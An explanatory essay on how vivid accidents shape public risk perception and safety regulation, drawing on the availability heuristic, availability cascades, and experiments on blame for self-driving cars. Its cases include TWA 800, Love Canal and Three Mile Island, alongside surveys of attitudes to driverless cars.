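# How public reaction to vivid AI failures shapes safety regulation

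## Perceived risk, base rates and rules made after accidents

Governments write many of their safety rules after accidents. When news of a crash, leak or malfunction spreads, people come to see the activity behind it as more dangerous than they had thought, and legislators or regulators respond. Governments have made rules this way for aviation, road traffic and nuclear power. They have begun to do the same for artificial intelligence, first for self-driving cars and more recently for chatbots and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). Psychologists, lawyers and political scientists have studied this pattern since the 1970s, and they still disagree about how much of the public's reaction is mistaken.

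The crash of TWA flight 800 off New York in July 1996 killed all 230 people on board, and many Americans suspected a bomb. Forty-five days after its creation, a White House commission proposed extensive new safeguards against terrorism, and President Clinton signed most of them into law within another month. Yet the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein report in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) that the rate of fatal accidents in commercial aviation had fallen by about 95 per cent between 1960 and 1995, from 0.011 to 0.0005 per million aircraft miles. They thought the new measures might even increase deaths, because more expensive and slower flights would lead some travellers to drive, which is more dangerous. In 2000 the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the cause was a fuel tank explosion, most likely set off by an electrical fault,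 and not a bomb.

The figure of 0.0005 is a base rate, which is how often a harm occurs per unit of activity. The amount of activity, here miles flown, is the exposure. Perceived risk is how dangerous people judge the activity to be, which researchers measure through surveys, experiments or behaviour. The pace of the official response is how soon rules or orders follow the event. Its form is the kind of rule or order, such as a ban, a restriction on part of an operation, a duty to report incidents, or a required safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. The response to flight 800 was fast, but its form suited a suspected cause that turned out to be wrong.

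A new technology has had little use, so its base rate of accidents is uncertain. In May 2016 a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a truck, killing the car's owner. Kahl (2021) notes in *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* that every major American news organisation covered the crash, while none of the more than 40,000 other traffic deaths in the country that year received nearly as much attention. Tesla responded that there had been one death in just over 130 million miles on Autopilot, compared with one in 94 million miles for all American vehicles.

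That comparison was weak. Drivers used Autopilot mostly on highways, which are safer per mile than other roads, and one death is very little data for calculating a rate. If deaths occur independently and at a steady rate, observing one gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.03 to 5.6 for the expected number. Over 130 million miles, that is 0.02 to 4.3 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with an American average of 1.06 by Tesla's figure. The 2016 record was therefore consistent with Autopilot being anything from far safer than ordinary driving to about four times as dangerous.

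### Why perceived risk departs from base rates

Few people look up a rate before they form a view. In *Availability* (1973), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one of their experiments, participants heard a list of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other, then judged whether it included more men or more women. Eighty of the 99 participants wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Tversky and Kahneman called this shortcut the availability heuristic. It often works because common things are usually easier to recall, but it fails when something other than frequency makes an example memorable.

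Perceived risk depends partly on how recently an accident happened. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) describes how the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply after an earthquake and then declines steadily as memories fade. News coverage also affects perceived risk, and it affects even the records that specialists keep. *Risky Artificial Intelligence* (Lupo, 2023) examined three public databases of AI incidents, all of which draw on media reports.

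Some well-publicised hazards frighten people much more than others, and availability does not explain why. The psychologist Paul Slovic summarised his studies of this question in *Perception of Risk*, published in *Science* in 1987. Participants rated dozens of hazards on scales such as how voluntary the risk was, how new, and how well scientists understood it. Statistical analysis reduced most of the scales to two dimensions. A hazard scores high on the first, "dread", if people feel they cannot control it, if it could kill many at once, and if those who bear the risk are not those who get the benefit. The second, "unknown risk", covers hazards that are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. Dread mattered most, and the higher a hazard scored on it, the more strongly people wanted strict regulation. When members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked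 thirty activities and technologies by risk, they put nuclear power first. Experts, whose rankings closely followed annual deaths, put it twentieth.

A robotaxi, a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver, has several of the traits that make a risk less acceptable to people. It is new, the passenger cannot control it, and few people understand how it makes decisions. Kahl adds algorithm aversion, the tendency to lose faith in a machine sooner than in a person after similar errors.

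Strong emotion also makes people less sensitive to probability. Sunstein calls this probability neglect, in which frightened people attend to how bad an outcome would be and too little to how likely it is. The psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee demonstrated it in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). Their typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. For a painful but harmless electric shock, the same 99-fold rise in probability raised the amount by less than half, from $7 to $10. Sunstein describes the neglect as partial. People do respond to large differences in probability, though less than standard theory predicts, and they respond more when they can see what they would have to give up for a precaution. He cites a study in which frequent flyers would give up less money and waiting time than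 other people for extra airline security.

All these experiments test people one at a time, but outside the laboratory people watch each other. Kuran and Sunstein describe how this can produce an "availability cascade": some people voice alarm, which brings the danger more readily to other people's minds, and they voice alarm in turn. People join in because they want to be right and because they want approval. For example, a woman who knows nothing about a waste site hears three neighbours call it dangerous and reasonably concludes that they can't all be mistaken. If one of them had doubts but hid them for fear of seeming callous, she unknowingly treats that neighbour's agreement as evidence.

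Kuran and Sunstein's most detailed example of the process is Love Canal, a neighbourhood of Niagara Falls, New York, built around an old canal that held more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. The canal overflowed in 1976, and the local press began to report residents' fears. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in basements, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judged to be no threat. In June 1978 Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, noticed the newspaper stories. She went door to door with a petition and urged neighbours to report every symptom they had. In August the state health commissioner declared an emergency and, as a precaution, sought to move pregnant women and children under two out of the area. Residents took this as confirmation of their fears and asked how the area could be safe for anyone else if it was unsafe for infants.

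Governor Hugh Carey, in a close race for re-election, then agreed to relocate 239 families at state expense, and President Carter declared a federal emergency. Within days, scientists who had re-examined the evidence signalled that officials had overstated the danger. People remained afraid, and those who voiced doubts were accused of helping a cover-up. In May 1980 the *New York Times* put a leaked study on its front page. The study, which had not yet been peer-reviewed, reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents, and other scientists later discredited it. Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families that month, and Congress passed the Superfund law before the end of the year, setting aside $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites across the country.

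Corrections tend to come too late to stop a cascade. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, would give cancer to about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The EPA put the figure at one in 111,000. By the time it announced this, shops had taken apples off their shelves, and one caller had asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. Officials can also go along with a fear they don't share. Kuran and Sunstein suggest that after TWA flight 800 crashed, the responsible officials did not believe terrorists had attacked it, but would have looked reckless if they had denied it.

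These examples cannot show how often cascades mislead, because Kuran and Sunstein chose them to fit the theory. They accept that other cascades have drawn attention to serious problems that officials had ignored. Their verdict on Love Canal is also less secure now. In 1999 they wrote that nobody had shown a significant risk to anyone, but a follow-up by New York's health department, published in 2011, found more premature births than expected among children born there.

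### How an event becomes a rule

Many alarming events do not lead to new laws. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland described the "focusing events" that can change the political agenda. They are sudden, harmful and fairly rare, and the public and policymakers learn of them at about the same time, so officials and companies cannot define the problem before anyone else hears of it. Writers on AI use a narrower term, "warning shot", for a limited failure that they expect to make people take a larger future danger seriously. Birkland argued that focusing events have the most effect where organised groups are ready to use them. Congress had argued over oil-spill liability for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and it passed a law the next year.

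John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) supplies the other half of the explanation. Kingdon, also a political scientist, described three mostly separate streams: problems people have noticed, solutions specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. Occasionally the three come together in what Kingdon called a policy window, which soon closes. Love Canal fits the model well. The overflowing canal was the problem. The EPA already had a solution, because its staff had begun drafting a law on contaminated sites before the publicity of 1978. The politics were favourable because Carey was up for re-election in 1978 and Carter was fighting Edward Kennedy for the Democratic nomination in 1980.

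If Kingdon is right, an accident affects the pace of regulation more than its form. The window is short, so legislators use whatever someone has already drafted, which may not address the cause of the accident. Investigators usually need longer than that to find the cause, and the inquiry into flight 800 took four years.

A slower process can fit the rule to the evidence. Lupo argues that engineers often cannot find the weak points of a complex technology until something goes wrong, so accidents give regulators information as well as pressure to act. In one of Lupo's examples, analyses of past accidents led the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for air travel, to set language tests for pilots and air traffic controllers. It began the programme in 2008 and gave member states until March 2011 to comply.

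The same mechanisms can also produce too little regulation. Harms that kill people one at a time, in familiar ways, seldom become focusing events. Kuran and Sunstein estimate that smoking was killing about 400,000 Americans a year while Love Canal filled the news, yet the government did little about it beyond health warnings, and it subsidised tobacco farmers. Bostrom reports in *Risk Perceptions* that EPA experts in 1987 put indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of a list of 31 environmental problems, while polls from about the same time found the public most worried about chemical waste and water pollution. Radon is a naturally occurring gas, colourless and odourless, that seeps into houses without any company being responsible. Cars had been killing people since the nineteenth century, and by 1966 they were killing about 50,000 a year in the United States. Lupo dates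 to that period the country's shift from blaming drivers to requiring cars that protect the people inside them.

Long quiet periods have a similar effect. People on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no flood lately. A cascade can also spread calm as easily as alarm, because people who worry when nobody else does look foolish. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) proposed a framework for both cases, in which social processes can amplify or dampen the public response to a hazard. The availability heuristic can also be used to counter neglect. Sunstein writes in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that people protect themselves better when someone reminds them of times when things went wrong.

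### Is it a mistake to depart from base rates?

In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, described a case from his own court about a waste site in New Hampshire. The site was already clean enough for a child to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year without significant harm. The dispute was over spending another $9.3 million to raise this to 245 days, although the land was a swamp where no children played. Breyer blamed such spending on a cycle in which public fear prompts Congress to write rigid laws, and agencies working with uncertain science then make choices that do little to restore public trust. He wanted a small corps of career officials, shielded from day-to-day politics, with the authority to move effort from minor risks to major ones.

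Sunstein reached a similar view through psychology. With Kuran, he recommended peer review of risk findings, cost-benefit analysis and more protection for regulators from sudden public demands. Their best argument is that badly aimed rules fail to save people who could have been saved. They report that rules on steering columns and space heaters cost about $100,000 for each life saved, while rules on some carcinogens cost well over $10 million. They also cite an estimate that the United States could save 60,000 more lives a year for the same money. Those people have no campaigner and will never be on television, so only someone who counts lives will take their side. The figures are open to dispute. Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, argued in 1998 that tables of such figures inflate the cost of preventing slow diseases such as cancer, partly because they discount future deaths.

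Slovic replies first that a count of deaths leaves out other differences between risks. A skier and someone who lives beside a chemical plant may run the same annual risk of dying, but the skier chose the risk, can stop taking it, and enjoys skiing. Most people think these differences matter morally, and it is hard to see what expertise would entitle an official to overrule them. On this reading, much of the gap between the public's risk rankings and the experts' arises because the two groups are answering different questions. Kahan and Slovic (2006) conclude in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that a real commitment to democracy rules out dismissing the public's perceptions as products of limited reasoning.

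In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), the legal scholar Dan Kahan, Slovic and two others go further and argue that attitudes to risk express convictions about how people ought to live together. A quarrel about nuclear power, for example, is partly a quarrel about industry and authority. On this view, expert cost-benefit analysis settles a contested moral question while appearing to settle a technical one. They allow that this may be the best argument for such analysis, because it keeps a divisive kind of politics out of the law, and they leave open what procedure would do better. Their argument also makes public judgement harder to defend, because the more closely people's fears follow their moral outlook, the less we can learn from those fears about how dangerous a thing is.

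The two camps are closer on values than the titles of their papers suggest. Kuran and Sunstein accept that a government may spend more on an involuntary risk than on a voluntary one that kills as many people, provided that citizens still prefer this after reflecting on the facts. Sunstein also concedes, in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), that fear is itself a cost, and that government should reduce even unjustified fear where the benefits exceed the costs. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the weeks after an accident, when nobody has had time to reflect and there is a political opportunity to pass new rules.

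Slovic's other argument, which matters more for new technologies, is that an accident has signal value apart from the harm it does, because people can learn from it how likely future accidents are and what they might be like. Slovic observed that a train wreck that kills many people may cause little stir outside their families, because everyone understands trains. But a small accident at a nuclear reactor can have enormous consequences if people take it as a sign of worse to come.

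A simple model shows when such a reading is reasonable. Suppose there have been *a* accidents over *b* miles, giving an estimated accident rate of *a*/*b*. After *t* more miles and one more accident, the standard Bayesian update gives (*a* + 1)/(*b* + *t*). If the new accident comes almost at once, the estimate rises by 0.1 per cent when *a* is 1,000 and doubles when *a* is 1. A strong reaction to one accident can therefore be mistaken for a mature technology but reasonable for a new one. The crash of Flight 800 was no reason to think airliners in general were much less safe. A bomb would have been different, because bombers may strike again and the past rate of attacks is a poor guide to their plans, so some extra caution was defensible while the cause was unknown.

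Sunstein allows that people might do well to attend to the worst case when nobody can assign a probability. Early Autopilot was close to that position. One death in 130 million miles was consistent with a rate anywhere from 0.02 to 4.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so the public had no precise base rate to defer to. The cause of a crash can also be more informative than the number of crashes. A drunk driver's crash is evidence about that driver, but when a software fault causes a crash, every car with the same software has the fault, and investigators can find that out from a single case.

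## Experiments on how people judge machine errors

Psychologists test whether people judge a machine's failure differently from a person's by describing the same error to two groups, telling one that a person made it and the other that a machine did. Since the error is the same, any difference in the groups' answers comes from what people believe about machines. Most of these experiments are about self-driving cars or software that calculates government benefits.

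The best-known finding is algorithm aversion, described by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in 2015, in which people lose faith in machines more quickly than in other people. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) explains that people who don't know how well an algorithm or a human adviser performs have no preference between them. The aversion appears after they see bad advice, unless the algorithm can learn. For some tasks, such as estimating quantities, people prefer the algorithm from the start. The aversion is therefore largely a reaction to seeing an error, which is why it matters for accidents.

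### How safe a self-driving car has to be

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 4,566 people how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. They preregistered all three studies, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. In the first, 1,745 Americans from a nationally representative panel imagined ordering a ride from Uber or Lyft. Half set the lowest level of safety they would accept from a self-driving car, and half set it for a human driver. The scale ran from 0 (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100 (no accidents at all). Only 11 per cent would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 per cent safer than average. Even when both were 75 or 90 per cent safer than average, fewer people would accept the self-driving car than the human driver.

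Participants also estimated what percentage of accidents would be avoided if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66 per cent, and those who rated their own driving highly demanded more safety from the car. Shariff and colleagues connect this to the better-than-average effect, the tendency of most people to think they are better than average at common tasks.

The figure of 66 per cent does not by itself prove that people overrate themselves, because a few bad drivers can cause most accidents. Suppose that over some period, eight of ten drivers have one accident each and the other two have sixteen each, for a total of 40. If all ten drove like the eight, there would be 10 accidents, or 75 per cent fewer, so the eight could truthfully claim to be much safer than average. The second study, with 896 Americans, avoided this problem by asking people where they ranked. Only half of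 drivers can be safer than the median driver, yet the median participant claimed to be safer than 76 per cent of drivers.

A safe driver has good reason to turn down a self-driving car that is only 10 per cent safer than average, since the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. If people demand more than this because they overrate their own driving, correcting their self-image should lower the demand. Shariff and colleagues tested this in May 2018, two months after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. About half of their 1,925 online participants first read an explanation of the better-than-average effect, with driving as one of the examples. On average, this group then placed themselves at the 61st percentile of drivers, and the others at the 73rd. The group that read the explanation also set a lower standard for a human driver, but not a detectably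 different one for a self-driving car. Across the whole study, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79 per cent of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68 per cent.

That result weakens the self-image explanation. The link in the first two studies could have another cause, such as some people picking high numbers on any slider. Shariff and colleagues accept that self-image may have little causal influence on what people demand of self-driving cars. Their other explanation, algorithm aversion, mostly names the gap between 79 and 68 without explaining it.

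Demanding very high safety before release could lead to more deaths. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate by RAND, an American research institute, that releasing self-driving cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect. But people deciding whether to ride in a new car will not have the safety figure that survey respondents had. RAND also estimates that showing a car to be slightly safer than human drivers would take billions of miles of driving. In the meantime, people have to judge from what they hear, including news of crashes.

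Promises of safety may make news of a failure more damaging. In a 2003 study described by Shariff and colleagues, Koehler and Gershoff found that people awarded larger punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. Participants also preferred a vaccine with a 2 per cent chance of not working to one with a 1 per cent chance of not working and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing harm. Koehler and Gershoff called this betrayal aversion. People may react the same way when a car advertised as safer than human drivers hits somebody.

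### From one machine to others

After one company's self-driving car crashes, people may distrust every company's self-driving cars. Longoni and colleagues studied this generalisation in 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. In one, 205 people read a news story, based on a real case, about a woman with cerebral palsy in Arkansas who lost 24 of her 56 weekly hours of home care. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a state employee had. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group then rated how likely another algorithm was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky, and the second group rated how likely another person was to do so. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Longoni and colleagues found similar gaps in a nationally representative sample of 300 people and among 202 people with a background in computing.

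The researchers call the effect algorithmic transference and attribute it to people's tendency to see the members of an outgroup, a group they don't belong to, as much alike. When 300 people rated how far various agents belonged to the same group as themselves, they gave humans 5.34 out of 7 and algorithms 1.86. In another study, 502 people rated how similar either the algorithms or the employees doing such work in different states were likely to be. The average rating was higher for algorithms (5.60 against 4.46), and this perceived similarity statistically accounted for most of the difference in expected failures. Participants who scored well on a test of knowledge about AI generalised as much as the rest.

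The explanation implies that people should stop generalising if they learn that the systems differ. In a further study, Longoni and colleagues told some of the 403 participants that different contractors had trained the algorithms and that the algorithms had very little in common. The expected failure of the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. This note nearly told participants the answer, so the study is weak evidence of what people would conclude unprompted. The result does count against the simpler theory that people distrust all algorithms equally. The effect also disappeared when a person would use the second algorithm as an aid and make the final decision. However, none of the main studies included a group that read about no failure, so they can't show how much the bad news raised people's expectations of failure.

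Whether transference is a mistake depends on how alike the machines are. Suppose a share *p* of all systems has a certain fault and one system has just failed because of it. If a second system runs the same software with probability *s*, and is otherwise no more likely than any other to have the fault, then it has the fault with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)*p*. If *p* is 5 per cent, this probability is 5 per cent for two unrelated systems (*s* = 0), 24 per cent when *s* is 20 per cent, and 100 per cent for two cars running identical software (*s* = 1).

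It is reasonable to distrust a whole robotaxi fleet after one car makes a software error, because the other cars run the same software. Longoni and colleagues point out that American agencies build their own systems or buy them from various contractors, so a failure in Arkansas is weak evidence about Kentucky's system. But participants had no way of knowing this, and might sensibly have guessed that the two states had hired the same firm. It is harder to say how much the error should reduce trust in a rival company's robotaxis. They run different software, but the rival's engineers may have used similar sensors and training methods and overlooked the same rare situations.

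In a study with 299 people, Longoni and colleagues attributed the same error to an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants thought another algorithm was more likely to fail (5.14) than another person (4.46) or another brand (4.21). A headline about "a self-driving car" might therefore spread more distrust to competitors than one that names the company.

In *Who Has The Right of Way, Autonomous Vehicles or Drivers?* (Wong, 2019), 600 drivers in Britain and Hong Kong read a report of an imaginary fatal crash between a self-driving car and a pedestrian. Drivers who read a detailed description of the victim and the crash thought self-driving cars were less safe than did drivers who read a version with facts and statistics. The availability heuristic could explain this difference, but so could the factual version's more favourable content, which included a description of the cars' advanced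 equipment and made-up figures for the accidents and deaths they had prevented.

### Who gets the blame

Evidence on blame is more mixed. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) gave 206 people in Britain six short illustrated stories about traffic incidents. Half were told that the driver was an experienced person, and half that it was an advanced autonomous system, both with impeccable safety records. In one story, a child runs out between parked cars and the vehicle swerves. Each story could end in a near miss, a collision without injuries or a collision with injuries. In five of the six stories, participants blamed the machine more than the person for the same manoeuvre, but only when there was a collision. This suggests that near misses do little to turn the public against machines in particular.

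Participants blamed the human driver more in the sixth story, in which the car passes a stopped bus and hits pedestrians who step out in front of it. Zhang and colleagues suspected that people expect a human driver to see such an accident coming. They tested this on another 200 people with two versions of each of four stories. In one version, a pedestrian at the kerb faces the road and looks both ways before stepping out, while in the other the pedestrian faces away and steps backwards into the road. Participants tended to blame the human driver more when there was a warning and the machine more when there was none. The effect was small (p = 0.032). It fits the idea that people expect machines to react faster and humans to read a situation better, and so blame whichever driver they think should have avoided the crash.

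In the first of these experiments, people also seemed to judge human drivers as individuals but self-driving cars as examples of their kind, which fits algorithmic transference. Their prior trust in self-driving cars was a good predictor of their trust in the particular car after an incident, with correlations of about 0.6. For human drivers, the correlations were below 0.3.

Legality also affects how people assign blame. *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) used scenarios in which vehicles crossed the white line in the middle of the road, for example to avoid a pedestrian. Participants blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for crossing a solid line, which was illegal. When crossing was legal, the difference in blame depended on how urgent the situation was.

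A much larger experiment in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?* (Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the extra blame may not last. Its 2,647 participants played an investigator looking into a collision between a taxi and another car. When they knew almost nothing about the cause, they gave a self-driving taxi 64.0 on a blame scale from 0 to 100 and a human taxi driver 59.8. After they received five pieces of evidence, such as whether the driver could have foreseen the crash and had tried to prevent it, they blamed the two about equally. If people react to real crashes in the same way, they blame the machine too readily in the first days, when little is known about the cause and the pressure on politicians is greatest.

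Some experiments have found no difference, or a difference in the opposite direction. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 participants on driving, medicine and military decisions in which a person and a machine acted independently. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, and it made no difference whether that was the person or the machine. However, these studies could have missed a small difference. A study that compares two groups of about 105 people has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.39 standard deviations, and the initial gap that Stojilović and colleagues found was only 0.16. Designs in which each participant judges several cases can detect smaller differences.

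Results differ again when a person and a machine share control of one car. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants blamed the human driver more when both had made errors. When only one had erred, participants blamed that one more. The researchers who ran it worried that the public might under-react, and that juries, if they set the standard for such cars, might be too lenient on faulty automation. But *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, from the Society for Risk Analysis, describes a study of partly automated cars with the opposite result. The wording of the stories may explain some of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues note that one experiment in this area used the word "malfunction" for the machine's error and "inattentiveness" for the human's.

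The difference in how people treat the machine and the driver is small compared with the difference in how they treat the companies involved. Stojilović and colleagues found that participants gave the company behind the self-driving taxi 68.4 out of 100 and the company employing the human driver 34.8, a difference of about one standard deviation. This was more than six times the initial gap between the self-driving car and the driver. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 participants divided blame among five parties after a car hit a pedestrian. If the car was fully autonomous, they put little blame on its user and a lot on the manufacturer and the government. They also blamed the government more for severe crashes than for mild ones. Officials therefore have their own reason to act against the company after a severe crash, even if the public judges machines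 no more harshly than people.

### What people say in surveys

Surveys show that most people are wary of driverless cars. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). It found that 71 per cent would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in one, while 7 per cent would be extremely or very comfortable. Among those who had taken a ride, 40 per cent were extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5 per cent of those who had not.

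People who are already comfortable are more likely to take a ride, so the gap in comfort between riders and non-riders does not prove that riding reduces fear. Pew's figures show how strong this self-selection would have to be to explain the whole gap. Comfortable riders made up about 2 per cent of adults (40 per cent of the 5 per cent who had ridden), and comfortable people who had never ridden made up a little under 5 per cent. So about 30 per cent of comfortable people had taken a ride, compared with about 3 per cent of everyone else. If riding changed nobody's mind, comfortable people must have been about nine times as likely to try it. That is quite possible, because the service runs in a limited number of cities and nervous people can easily avoid it. To measure the effect of riding, researchers would have to offer rides to people chosen at random, or at least question the same people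 before and after.

American attitudes to self-driving cars have moved in both directions in recent years. The share of drivers afraid of them rose from 55 per cent in 2022 to 68 per cent in 2023, according to figures from the motoring organisation AAA reported by Automotive Fleet. It fell to about six in ten in 2025, according to Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*. *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that comfort with robotaxis declined over that period and that malfunction was the most common worry. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025), a September survey of 1,164 Americans, 25 per cent were very or somewhat enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars. That share rose to 32 per cent in May 2026, according to YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026).

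These questions all measure more than perceived risk. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners were uncomfortable with self-driving cars but tended to believe they would one day be as safe as human-driven ones. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary, with 73 per cent uneasy, and Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that they feared job losses most, a concern that a perfect safety record would not address. People also judge ordinary driving generously. In YouGov's *Transportation* (2026), 75 per cent of Americans called driving a car safe and 66 per cent said the same of riding a bus, although buses have a far lower death rate per passenger mile.

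People may not act as they say they would. In August 2025 YouGov found that, at the same price and convenience, 78 per cent of Americans would choose a taxi with a human driver and 9 per cent a driverless one. Real passengers seldom face that choice, because prices and waiting times differ. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that in 2026 Americans' impression of the robotaxi company Waymo got worse while more of them considered using it. Shariff and colleagues warn that the safety thresholds in their studies were hypothetical and that actual behaviour could differ substantially.

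Inferring political demand from such answers is harder still. Someone can refuse to ride in a driverless car without wanting to ban others from doing so. In Britain, at least, the two attitudes were about equally common when YouGov (2026) surveyed 5,168 adults in January: 62 per cent said that fully driverless cars should not be allowed on British roads, and 68 per cent were unwilling to be a passenger in one. But answering a survey takes little effort, and the answer doesn't show whether the person would sign a petition or change their vote over the issue. The experiments also leave out the neighbours, campaigners and repeated news coverage that turned Love Canal into a national issue.

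Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose. In a June poll reported by Fox 26 Houston (Ardary, 2026), Texans supported self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. The British question let people choose only between allowing the cars and not allowing them, so it did not measure how many opponents would accept them under stricter rules.

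## Three Mile Island and Piper Alpha

An accident's death toll is a poor guide to how much the rules change afterwards. The 1979 meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time, yet it led to hundreds of new requirements for American reactors. The 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 men. Britain passed its main regulations in response four years later, and they changed the kind of law that governed offshore safety.

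### What happened at Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators failed at Three Mile Island's second reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The valve then stuck open, but the control panel indicated that it had closed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the operators had no gauge for the water level in the core, so they did not realise that cooling water was escaping. They cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the core melted.

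Very little radiation got out. The roughly two million people in the surrounding area received an average of about 1 millirem each, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Someone at the edge of the site would have received less than 100 millirem, about as much as a year of natural background radiation there. In *Three Mile Island* (2004), the historian J. Samuel Walker reports that a federal team expected about one additional cancer death among everyone living within 50 miles. In 1997, researchers at the University of North Carolina concluded instead that the accident had increased leukaemia and lung cancer. But a University of Pittsburgh team that followed 32,135 people from within five miles of the plant found almost no difference between observed and expected cancers up to 1998.

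Far more people left than officials had advised to go. The governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, a group that NIRS, an anti-nuclear organisation, estimated at about 3,400 people. A telephone survey summarised in *Research Information Letter # 82* (Budnitz, 1980) found that about 144,000 people left, 39 per cent of the population within 15 miles. They stayed away for five days on average, at a mean cost of $198 per household. As at Love Canal, advising only some people to leave may have led everyone else to think they were in danger too.

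This hardly seems an overreaction, given what anyone knew that week. The experts did not realise that the core had melted. Walker judges that if they had, they would have recommended a full evacuation and the governor would have ordered one. But the steel vessel around the core did not fail, and less than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of 64 million in the core.

The accident's signal value was therefore much greater than its harm. Before 1979, the industry and the NRC had considered a severe accident almost inconceivable. Days after the crisis, one NRC employee said it had shown "there are an awful lot of things we just don't know about reactors".

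Some of those things were already on record before the accident. In 1977 a similar sequence of failures began at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, but an operator closed another valve and stopped the leak. Regulators could have learned from that near miss most of what they later learned from Three Mile Island. An engineer also warned that year that the water-level readings could mislead operators in this way. Neither the reactor's manufacturer nor the NRC acted effectively on either warning. The GAO's *Three Mile Island*, a review by Congress's auditors, noted that the NRC had known of many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important.

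### The new rules and their results

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, and gave it six months from its first meeting to report. In October 1979, it concluded that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have remained a minor incident without human error. It blamed poor training, confusing control rooms and companies that failed to share what they knew, and it criticized the NRC just as severely. Its 44 recommendations dealt mainly with these problems. A proposal to halt new construction permits narrowly failed to win a majority of the commissioners.

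The NRC had stopped issuing licences while it worked out what to change. It then required better operator training and clearer instruments, and set up an office to analyse operating data from every plant so that it would not miss another incident like the one at Davis-Besse. By March 1983, the NRC's list had grown to 349 items comprising 6,000 tasks, of which 72 per cent were complete (Oregon Daily Emerald, 1983). The pause in licensing reduced the pressure to write permanent rules at once, and most of the rules matched the investigations' findings, unlike the security measures introduced after the crash of TWA flight 800.

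From August 1980, no new plant could get an operating licence without a satisfactory emergency plan, but the NRC had no power to make state or local governments prepare one. The NRC had foreseen that governments could keep a plant from operating by not cooperating. At Shoreham on Long Island, a utility finished building a reactor, but the county refused to take part in evacuation planning and the plant never entered commercial service.

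The companies also began to police each other, and within nine months of the accident they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, rates them and shows the results to other utilities' executives. They acted largely out of self-interest, since a serious accident at one badly run plant could ruin them all. They seem to have expected the public to generalise from one reactor to the rest, much as participants in Longoni and colleagues' experiments did with algorithms. INPO could be tough on its members. After inspectors discovered in 1987 that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania routinely slept on duty, the NRC closed the plant for two years and INPO pressed the company's board until it replaced its top managers.

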